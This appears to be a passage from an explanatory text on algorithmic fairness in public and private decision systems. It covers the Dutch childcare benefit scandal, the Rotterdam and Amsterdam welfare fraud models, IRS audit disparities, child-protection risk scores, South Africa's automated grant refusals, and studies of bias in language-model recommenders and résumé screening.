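A better target solved most of the problem in the hospital program. More data on costs would not have helped, because even with perfect information the program would still have predicted a cost of 8 for the patient who got too little care. In credit, default is already a reasonable target, but lenders lack good information about who will default, so better data would help.

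More data can supply that information, though it may take a lot. If each new record is independent and equally informative, raising the reliability from 0.6 to 0.9 takes six times as many records. The kind of data also matters. In Blattner and Nelson's study, adding people's payday loans to their files did not narrow the gap. Training a separate model for each group or giving minority applicants more weight did not narrow it either, since neither adds information to a thin file.

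Adding data has worked better in speech recognition. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used software to pick out recordings in the dialect and trained a speech recognizer further on them. The recognizer's error rate for the dialect fell by 7.7 per cent, and the gap in error rates between the dialect and mainstream American English narrowed by 38.9 per cent.

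Separate thresholds are a third option. In the hospital example, lowering the cutoff from 9 to 7.2 for patients who get 80 per cent of the care they need would correct the error exactly. In practice, the shortfall varies between patients, so a lower cutoff for all Black patients would help some who already get full care and do too little for others.

Adjusting thresholds works less well when data is thin. A lender could accept the person with an estimate of 672 by lowering the cutoff to 670 for people with short records. But this would also accept others with the same estimate who deserve 620, because the lender still could not tell them apart. More of these borrowers would default, which would damage their credit further. Baumann found cases in which rules meant to make decisions fairer left some subgroups significantly worse off. American law also forbids lenders from setting cutoffs by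 race. In speech recognition, changing a threshold cannot correct the wrong words in a transcript.

### More data can mean more monitoring

Gathering more data about a poorly served group can expose it to more monitoring. Software that finds recordings in African American English can help train a better speech recognizer, but a company or police force could use the same software to guess which callers are Black. A lender that starts to record rent payments may discover reliable tenants, but it will also see every late payment. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, argue that some problems should not be solved by collecting more data. They give the example of predictive policing, where a more accurate model would leave many of the ethical concerns in place. The Essex police cameras, which were better at recognising Black men, raise the same difficulty.

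The objection is strongest when the people who supply the data gain little from it. Payday-loan records, for example, reveal more about poor borrowers' finances without making their scores more comparable with other people's. The objection is weaker for speech recordings that volunteers provide for training, as long as nobody uses them for anything else. Refusing to collect data also harms the group, which continues to get worse service.

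Figueroa and colleagues favour collecting more health data about marginalized groups, partly so that governments can see where clinics or healthy food are lacking. They also describe a health-coaching system that let participants choose which information to share and which part of their health to work on. These choices give people some control, but anyone who shares less may get less useful advice.

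## From 2020: benefit claimants, parents and taxpayers singled out for investigation

Tax and benefits offices hold detailed records on most of the people they deal with, and many use software to decide whom to investigate. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported on a program that the national tax office had used since 2013 to check applications for childcare benefit. One of the program's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) draws on that report and on a parliamentary inquiry to describe how the program worked and what happened to the affected families.

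The tax office built the program by comparing old applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect. The program gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, and the office automatically approved those with low totals. For applications with the highest totals, the office suspended the family's payments and sent the file to an official, who could not see what had raised the score. Suppose that lacking Dutch citizenship added 2 points, and that the office reviewed every application with 10 or more. If a Dutch parent's application scored 9, an otherwise identical one from a Ghanaian parent would score 11, and only the Ghanaian parent would lose the money, at least until the review was over.

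The Dutch government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, since the factor raised the score of every applicant who wasn't Dutch. The benefit itself was open to parents of any citizenship who lived legally in the country and worked or studied.

### What the rules and the officials did

The worst losses came from rules that applied after an official had found a fault. The tax office could reclaim everything a family had received because of a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share of the childcare bill. The benefit covered up to 96 per cent of costs for the poorest families and a third for the richest. On a bill of €15,000, the poorest families would have to repay up to €14,400 and the richest about €5,000.

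If officials had labelled a parent who owed more than €3,000 a fraudster, the tax office assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. The office also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

Officials also singled out foreigners without using the program. After an alert involving 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

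Families lost their homes, and some marriages broke up under the strain. The parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. It admitted that the tax office had been more likely to investigate people with foreign or dual nationality. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims, and the state had promised at least €30,000 to each person it had wrongly accused.

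These figures cover the whole scandal, and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, notes that the extent of the program's role remains unclear. The citizenship factor made some families more likely to face a review, which the rules made ruinous. If the office had chosen families at random, the same rules would still have ruined many of them, but the damage would have been spread more evenly.

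### Inside Rotterdam's model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Reporters sent more than 100 requests for information about such systems to public bodies in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Rotterdam was the only city that handed over the model. It refused to release the training data, then accidentally disclosed them in the code behind some charts. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published the results in March 2023.

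The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, languages, the length of the person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions such as "Is this person female?" Each tree corrected errors from the earlier ones, and the total became a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, but others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

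To test the effect of a single characteristic on the score, the reporters made two copies of the training records. They marked everyone as male in one and female in the other, changed nothing else, and ran both through the model. The records marked female were 1.25 times as likely as those marked male to score above the high-risk threshold. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to score above it as people with good Dutch. When the reporters combined several characteristics, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to score above the threshold as a single Dutch man.

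Age affected scores more than anything else, and younger people scored higher, but the model was trained on very little data about them. The training data, which PS News (2023) puts at 12,707 past investigations, included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880.

These tests show that the city treated otherwise identical people differently because of their sex or language, but because the city withheld the outcomes of the investigations, they do not show whether the flags were less accurate for women or migrants. If younger people do break the rules more often, an accurate model would also give them higher scores.

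The model was not very accurate for anyone, however. The city's own evaluation found it only 50 per cent better than picking people at random. Random checks found violations, perhaps often honest mistakes, in about 21 per cent of recipients. The model would therefore find violations in about 32 of every 100 people investigated, and the other 68 would be investigated for nothing. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after its own tests found bias that the city could not remove, and later accepted the reporters' overall findings.

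### Learning only from people under suspicion

About half the people in Rotterdam's training data had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent in the random sample. The difference arises because a city finds out whether someone broke the rules only if it investigates them, so it trains its model on people whom officials already had some reason to check. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

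Suppose that 20 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women on welfare have failed to report something. The city checks 500 men at random and finds 100 violations. It also checks 500 women after tips from neighbours, which are right more often than chance, and finds 200. Its records show a violation rate of 20 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women. A model trained on these records will give women higher scores, although both groups fail to report at the same rate, and the resulting investigations can start a feedback loop like the one in police patrols.

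Rotterdam's data had this weakness because they came from a mix of random checks, anonymous tips and "theme" investigations. A theme investigation might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Collecting more records in the same way would not have helped.

Random checks do help, because they find violations in proportion to how often each group commits them. If the city checked 500 men and 500 women at random, it would find about 100 violations in each group. It would also find violations among people with low scores, which is the only way to learn whom the model misses. Rotterdam had results from some random checks and could have tested its model on those alone.

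The drawback of random checks is that they subject people to investigation without any reason to suspect them. They also have to be numerous when violations are rare. If 3 per cent of claimants commit fraud, 1,000 random checks will find about 30 cases, and only about three of these will come from a group that makes up a tenth of claimants. That is far too few to tell whether the group's fraud rate differs from everyone else's.

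### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. It was meant to take over the initial screening of welfare applications from caseworkers and send suspicious ones to investigators. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used only 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode.

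Leaving these out did not prevent a disparity. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results by citizenship:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
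| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The last row favours non-Dutch applicants, while the others favour Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants in these data merited investigation, so the conflict between measures from the COMPAS dispute applies here too. Amsterdam chose to equalise wrongful flags as a share of the whole group, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But a group with few honest applicants will have a small share of wrongful flags even if the model flags every honest applicant in it.

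The city then gave some training records more weight than others. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data merited investigation, and the city wants the model to learn from a rate of 50 per cent. It can count each of the 60 as 0.83 of a person and each of the other 40 as 1.25, so that each group adds up to about 50. Amsterdam did something like this for non-Western applicants and the reverse for Western ones. In tests, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not checked for it.

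From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men, the reverse of the first version's errors. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that merited investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on development and €35,000 on a consultancy.

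The extra investigations probably arose because the model's threshold suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half the training records were of people who merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it could be chance, given the size of the pilot. If the model had wrongly flagged 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men, for example, women would have been wrongly flagged 22 per cent more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five.

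Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought Smart Check was wrong from the start, because removing bias against migrants in general could leave it in place against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. A council representing welfare recipients also asked the city to stop, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

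Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that the city simply went back to relying on its caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The objection is fair, because Amsterdam had measured its caseworkers' bias, which few governments do, but corrected only the software. Still, the caseworkers' bias did not justify keeping a model that caused more investigations without finding problems more reliably.

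Other governments have continued to use such models, some with nationality as an input. Denmark's "Model Abroad" uses nationality to look for people who have moved away while still claiming benefits. Amnesty found that 90 per cent of the cases officials opened because of the model involved no fraud, Fortune (2024) reports. In the Netherlands, a commission warned of discrimination in data-driven fraud profiling and called for it to stop, NL Times reported on 8 May 2026.

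### Who gets a tax audit

The best evidence on whom governments single out comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, because it audits some people at random. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. It found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

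The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood:

odds of being Black = overall odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio compares how common the name or neighbourhood is among Black people with how common it is among others. About 12 per cent of Americans are Black, so the odds that a randomly chosen American is Black are 0.12 / 0.88, or about 0.14. If a taxpayer's first name is four times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice and the neighbourhood three times, the odds rise to about 3.3, a probability of 77 per cent. The formula assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race. This is not quite true, but the estimates fitted North Carolina voter records, which list race, reasonably well.

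The researchers used these probabilities to estimate the gap in audit rates in two ways. They first split each taxpayer between the two groups, so the taxpayer above counted as 77 per cent Black and 23 per cent non-Black. This gave audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, but it understates the gap because it blurs the groups. They also fitted a straight line to show how the audit rate rises with the probability of being Black. This tends to overstate the gap, because people with distinctively Black names may have lower incomes, which can also attract audits. The voter records confirmed both tendencies, so the true gap probably lies between the two results.

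Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Black people claim it more often, and the IRS audits its claimants more than most taxpayers. But among claimants, Black people were still 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as others to be audited. About two-thirds of audits of claimants happen before the IRS pays the refund, and people who don't reply to the audit letter usually lose the money.

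Black claimants might simply have owed more. Ordinary audits cannot settle this because of selective labels, so the researchers combined them with nearly 72,000 random ones:

audit rate among people who owe a given sum = share of audited people who owe it × group's audit rate ÷ share of the whole group who owe it

If the IRS audits 3 per cent of a group, 20 per cent of those audited owe about $5,000, and random audits show that 10 per cent of the whole group owe that much, then the audit rate among people who owe that much is 0.2 × 3 / 0.1 = 6 per cent. At every level of debt, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who owed similar amounts, so the disparity is in scrutiny.

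### Predicting an error or predicting the sum owed

The choice of what to predict accounts for much of the gap. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the IRS has historically used an algorithm that predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported anything. Suppose one person has a 90 per cent chance of a $500 error and another has a 30 per cent chance of a $20,000 error. A model that predicts whether there is any error will pick the first person, while one that predicts the sum owed will pick the second, whose expected error is $6,000, compared with $450 for the first.

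For EITC claimants, the main IRS program looked for a particular kind of error, wrongly claimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate what would happen if the IRS looked for all unpaid tax instead, while auditing the same number of claimants:

| How the IRS chooses EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
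| Highest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted total of unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest actual total of unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The change reverses the gap. Many wrongly claimed credits involve a child who does not meet the rules, for example because the claimant is not married to the child's parent. Such errors are more common among Black claimants, perhaps partly because fewer Black Americans are married. The largest unpaid sums come from people, disproportionately not Black, who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit. As with the hospital program that predicted costs, the problem was partly a target mismatch. But the actual gap was larger than differences in overclaiming would imply, so the model's design probably contributed too.

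The IRS can defend its approach on the grounds that checking a claim for a child by post is cheap. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Looking for all unpaid tax would raise the cost of EITC audits nearly tenfold, so the agency might have to do fewer of them. But each audit would find an average of about $10,200 in unpaid tax instead of $6,000, an increase far larger than the added cost.

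In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own initial work supported the finding that Black taxpayers may face more audits. That September, he said the IRS would substantially reduce the number of postal audits focused on the EITC and similar credits.

### Screening parents for child abuse

Child-protection agencies use similar scores to decide which families to investigate. A child can die if an agency misses a violent parent, so these agencies have a stronger case for accepting false alarms than a tax office does. But an investigation can lead to the removal of a child who was safe at home.

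Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used its Family Screening Tool since 2016. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, the software scores the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, and a worker decides whether to investigate. In a 2022 study, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared four years of workers' decisions with what the score alone would have recommended. Under the score alone, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children, and workers reduced that gap to 9 points.

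The county replied that workers can always override the tool, so a comparison with the score alone is hypothetical. This is a reasonable defence of how the county uses the tool, but it means the result depends on workers being willing to disagree with the score. The hospital doctors who reviewed patients' risk scores corrected much less of the bias. The tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which raises the same doubt as rearrest did for COMPAS, because the authorities decide on removals and may have been quicker to remove Black children.

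New York City's child-protection agency has used a predictive score since 2018 and now has six algorithms, according to Defector's highly critical article *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026). The original model is based on cases from 2013 and 2014 in which a child came to severe harm. Severe harm is a better outcome to predict than a child's removal from the home, because it depends less directly on the agency's own decisions.

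Its 279 variables are more troubling. They include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood, how the parents manage money and whether they were abused as children. Earlier contact with the agency also counts, even if the agency found no abuse, so a mistaken report can raise a family's score years later.

The agency's own audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups". The agency attributes this partly to real differences between the groups and partly to "implicit and systemic" problems. It also says the scores only set the order in which staff review cases. Even so, a family at the top of the list gets more scrutiny, and the city's yearly disclosures do not give enough detail about the data or how the scores are used for outsiders to judge whether the extra scrutiny is justified.

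### South Africa's automated refusals

Automated checks can also wrongly deny benefits to people who never face an investigation. South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It pays R370 a month, about $23. Rules passed in April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases made the software's decision final. The software searched government databases and applicants' bank accounts for signs of income.

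The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government put the target group at about 18.3 million, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Some people who lost the grant may not have been entitled to it, but the income test was clearly too crude, because any deposit could count against an applicant. Someone who borrowed money for food, or received a payment on a neighbour's behalf, could appear to have an income. People could appeal only online, which was little use to those the online system had already shut out.

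This software caused harm by applying a bad rule to millions of people, not by learning from biased records. Those who failed the test included some of the country's poorest people. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026.

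## From 2023: language models that rank content and job applicants

A language model can rank posts, films or job applicants by reading them. Earlier recommenders mostly learned from records of who had clicked on or rated what, and collaborative filtering ignored the content altogether. A company can instead give a language model the candidates and an instruction, such as "choose the ten most informative posts", and get back a list.

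The model ranks posts by their text, so a good post by someone with no followers can reach the top. It also needs no history of the user, so the Tamil film fan, whom collaborative filtering served badly because too few users shared her tastes, can describe what she likes. But the rankings also reflect preferences the model picked up in training, and changing a single word in the instruction can alter whose work it selects.

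Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, review research on these systems for the image-sharing service Pinterest. A language model may favour items that come early in the list it receives, or that appear often in its training text, which is a new source of popularity bias. It may also infer the user's race or gender. In one experiment they cite, names associated with the Black community lowered the price range of the restaurants a chatbot recommended.

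### Lists for people who state who they are

An early test, FaiRLLM, measured how much a stated identity changes a list. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, asked ChatGPT for 20 songs or films on behalf of a fan of a particular singer or director. They then repeated the request with one added detail, such as the fan's race, religion or country. They did this for 500 singers and 500 directors, and compared each list with the one for the fan who had given no such detail:

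overlap = titles on both lists ÷ titles on either list

Overlap is the number of titles two lists share divided by the number of different titles they contain, so two lists of 20 that share 15 titles have an overlap of 15/25, or 0.6. For films, the average overlap ranged from 0.33 for one racial label to 0.49 for another, or roughly 10 shared titles versus 13. For music, overlap hardly varied by race (0.74 to 0.75). When the added detail was a continent, the lists for "African" fans differed more from the default than those for "American" fans, in both English and Chinese.

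These results suggest who ChatGPT treated as its typical user, but they don't show who got worse recommendations. A list for a Nigerian fan may differ from the default because it relies on a stereotype, or because it includes Nigerian films that the fan would enjoy. Zhang and colleagues counted both kinds of difference as unfairness.

Unequal advice to different groups is easier to criticise when it concerns a career. In *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations*, Zheng (2024) gave profiles of Californian school leavers to GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, and asked which subjects they should study. GPT-3.5 was three times as likely to suggest science, technology, engineering or mathematics to an average Asian student as to an average African American student.

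### Whose posts a model selects

People seldom state their race in online posts, but a model that sees only their words may still treat racial groups differently. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had reported their age, race, sex, politics and five other characteristics in a survey. Earlier audits had usually guessed these characteristics from the posts themselves, which is circular because the wording that leads a researcher to label an author as Black may also be the wording that a model ranks lower.

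The researchers divided the posts by date into 100 pools of 100 and had a model pick ten from each. They used GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model worked with six instructions, which asked it simply to rank the posts or to favour those that were broadly appealing, popular, engaging, informative or controversial. There were also five levels of information:

- the text of the post alone
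- the text and facts about the author's account, such as its number of followers
- the text and the post's likes and retweets
- all of the above
- all of the above and the author's survey answers

Combining these choices gave 90 versions of the experiment, all with the same pools. The main measure was a group's share of the posts the model selected minus its share of the posts the model did not select. If Black authors wrote 8 per cent of the selected posts and 10 per cent of the rest, the gap would be −2 percentage points. The table gives some of the results from text alone.

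| Authors | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | +3.5 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | −2.7 |
| Left-leaning | +3.8 |
| Right-leaning | +2.6 |
| Centrist | −4.9 |
| Black | −1.6 to −2.7, depending on the model |

Gaps by sex were less consistent. Claude and Gemini favoured men's posts, while GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured women's.

Much of this follows from the kinds of posts the models selected. All three favoured posts that were longer, more negative and more opinionated, and above all posts about news and social issues. When the models were simply told to rank the posts, the share of posts on these topics was 27.6 percentage points higher among the selected posts than among the rest. These topics made up 48.7 per cent of posts by the oldest authors and 15.3 per cent of posts by authors aged 18 to 24, so topic works as a proxy for age. Suppose a model selects 15 per cent of posts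 on these topics and 5 per cent of all others, whoever wrote them. It will then select 9.9 per cent of the oldest group's posts and 6.5 per cent of the youngest group's, so an older author's post is about one and a half times as likely to appear.

Content explains only part of what the researchers found. When they allowed for topic, length, sentiment and similar features, the associations between author characteristics and selection shrank by a median of 32.8 per cent. Of the 78 associations that had been statistically significant, 25 no longer were. The disadvantage for Black authors remained significant only with Claude. The remaining gaps could come from unmeasured aspects of language or from the models inferring who the author was, and this kind of adjustment cannot separate the two.

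Engagement data generally widened the gaps. From text alone, the models selected authors with an average of about 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for those they passed over. When the models were also given likes and retweets, the average for selected authors rose to about 116,000. A few huge accounts dominate these averages. Groups that were already ahead tended to gain, because the models now also favored people who had received attention before. Older authors were among the exceptions and lost part of their lead.

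Adding the authors' survey answers changed little, so a platform cannot expect to remove these gaps by withholding race, age and sex. Stated identity could still matter when a model has less information, since these models received it only after they had the text and all the engagement data. The experiment did not test models given only a post and its author's race.

The instruction made a large difference. Men had almost no advantage when the models were told to find popular or engaging posts, but an advantage of 11.5 points when the models were told to find controversial ones. The instruction could also reverse which age group had the advantage. No instruction removed the gaps for every characteristic.

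A platform could defend some of these gaps by saying that its users want news and older people post more of it, so a feed with more posts by older people gives users what they want. This defence is weaker when the preference comes from the model, as it did in this experiment, where nobody had asked for news.

The size of the gaps on a real platform is uncertain. The survey sample was older and more centrist than Twitter's users, and some groups were very small, such as the 17 Asian authors. A real feed also adapts to each user and learns from their responses, which could widen or narrow the gaps. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and companies have since replaced them with stronger ones that may select differently. An author's characteristics also predicted selection much less well than the topic did. Politics, the strongest of them, explained 0.4 per cent of the variation in what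 the models selected, compared with 4.4 per cent for topic.

### The same résumé under different names

Unequal treatment is easier to test in hiring because résumés usually include a name. Economists have long sent employers pairs of applications that differ only in whether the name is more common among Black or white Americans. In a recent experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, applications with white-sounding names got a reply 1.6 percentage points more often. Researchers now run the same test on language models, and their results at first seem contradictory.

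In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington reported that language models favoured résumés with white-associated or men's names. They tested three embedding models, which are language models that turn a text into a list of numbers. A recruiter can use one to find the résumés whose numbers are closest to those of a job description. The researchers put 120 names on more than 500 résumés and compared the résumés with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. White-associated names came out ahead in 85 per cent of the statistical tests and Black-associated names in 9 per cent. Men's names came out ahead in 52 per cent and women's in 11 per cent. These figures don't show how large the differences were.

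In the same year, Johann Gaebler and colleagues tested models that generate text. They took real applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district, changed the details that indicated each applicant's race and sex, and asked the models to rate each application. The gaps in ratings were moderate, and the models rated women slightly higher than men.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) made the largest recent comparison, testing 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They invented four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a telephone interview.

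Most pairs got the same answer twice, so the result depends on the pairs that got different answers. GPT-3.5 gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, choosing the white-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12 per cent of all pairs. GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured white-sounding names and the only one that significantly favoured men. The table compares it with some of the later models.

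| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 points for white names | 1.92 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.80 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points for Black names | 2.12 points for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 points for Black names | 0.18 points for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | None detected | None detected |

The largest gap in favour of Black names, 3.01 points, came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. A larger model in the same family, released four months later, showed no significant racial gap. An employer therefore can't infer much about one model from testing another in the same family.

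A finding of no bias may also depend on how simple the test is. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that models that appeared fair in simple hiring tests showed bias when the tests included realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

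Selectivity alone can have this effect. Suppose a model rates applicants out of 100 and gives women one extra point. If nearly all applicants score between 70 and 90, an employer that interviews everyone above 50 will interview men and women at almost the same rate. If it interviews only those above 88, the extra point will decide many cases. Gao and colleagues' short prompt didn't limit how many applicants could be chosen, so GPT-5.4-mini might show a gap if it had to be more selective.

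### Why the tests disagree

The kind of model probably accounts for much of the disagreement. An embedding model measures how close two texts are, and a name affects that measurement like any other word. Wilson and Caliskan found that résumé length and how common the name was also influenced the results. Companies train chat models further using ratings of their answers from people or other models, partly to discourage prejudice. Gao and colleagues suggest that this training first overcorrected the preference for white and male names and later moved closer to neutral. The results for successive OpenAI models fit that account, but the study included only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any company trained its models.

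The wording of the task also affects how models judge applicants. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of the Japanese job market, reviews earlier tests and reports that scores favouring women are widespread. It also cites an experiment in which advertisements for jobs in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT gave those qualities the same emphasis when it judged applicants. A model could therefore favour women's names in general but still give lower scores to women whose résumés use different language from the advertisement.

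Most of the newer evidence on names suggests a preference for women and Black applicants, or no gap. Employers still have reason to check their models, because American employment law also protects white and male applicants, and a preference for Black names in one company's model does not help a Black applicant whom another company's model rejects. The 14 models were also mostly smaller and cheaper. Companies may well use such models to screen large numbers of résumés, but they may behave differently from the strongest current models.

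### Judging people by their dialect

A name is an open signal of race, and companies have trained their models to handle it carefully. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models can respond quite differently to African American English, a less obvious signal. Without mentioning race, they gave models pairs of short texts with the same meaning, one in the dialect and one in standard American English, and asked what the speaker was like.

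The models linked speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal cases where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. In invented murder cases, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of defendants who used the dialect and 22.8 per cent of those who used standard English. When asked directly about Black people, the newer models in the study gave mostly positive descriptions. Training with human feedback had made these open statements more positive without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

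This could explain why models favor Black names on résumés but treat Black people worse elsewhere. Résumés are short and formal, and the paired tests change only the name, so they cannot detect a penalty for the way someone writes or speaks. A cover letter, recorded interview or social media post gives a model much more language to assess. The dialect may also be part of the reason models selected Black authors' posts less often, although Pagan and colleagues did not test for that.

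Hofmann's experiments used models up to GPT-4 and had them judge people from a sentence in a tweet, which is artificial. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would behave in a real office. The method is still useful because an employer can test its own system the same way, using two versions of an applicant's answers.

### One model, many employers

A prejudiced recruiter affects the applicants to one company, but if hundreds of companies use the same model, they may all reject a person it underrates. If three employers each reject half of their applicants and decide independently, 12.5 per cent of people who apply to all three will be rejected everywhere. If they share a model and a cutoff, each still rejects half, but all three reject the same people, so the figure rises to 50 per cent.

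Rishi Bommasani and colleagues used this comparison as a measure in a 2022 study called *Picking on the Same Person*:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

In the example, the ratio is 50/12.5, or 4. In experiments on standard fairness datasets, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than would happen by chance. Building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it to each task.

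Jon Kleinberg, who had helped prove the theorem behind the COMPAS dispute, showed with Manish Raghavan in 2021 that sharing a model can also be bad for employers. Each company may have good reason to switch to an algorithm that is more accurate than its own recruiters. But if two companies use the same algorithm to hire from the same pool, the second to hire gets the runner-up from the same ranking, including its mistakes, whereas its own recruiters would have judged the applicants independently. Together, the companies can end up with worse staff than if both had kept the less accurate method, even if the algorithm is not biased against any group.

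Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had four possible answers, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

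These studies show that models share many mistakes, but none followed real people from one employer to the next. Employers also set different requirements and often have recruiters review the results, both of which reduce the overlap in mistakes. The danger is greatest for someone who applies for many similar jobs at companies that let the same software decide who passes the first screening.

### Mobley v. Workday

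Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that this happened to him. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software, and all of them rejected him, sometimes within hours. He sued Workday in February 2023. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that the software learns what a desirable applicant looks like from employers' existing workforces, and so repeats old biases. They also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, whose students are mostly Black men, could have indicated his race. Workday denies that its software is trained this way and that it discriminates.

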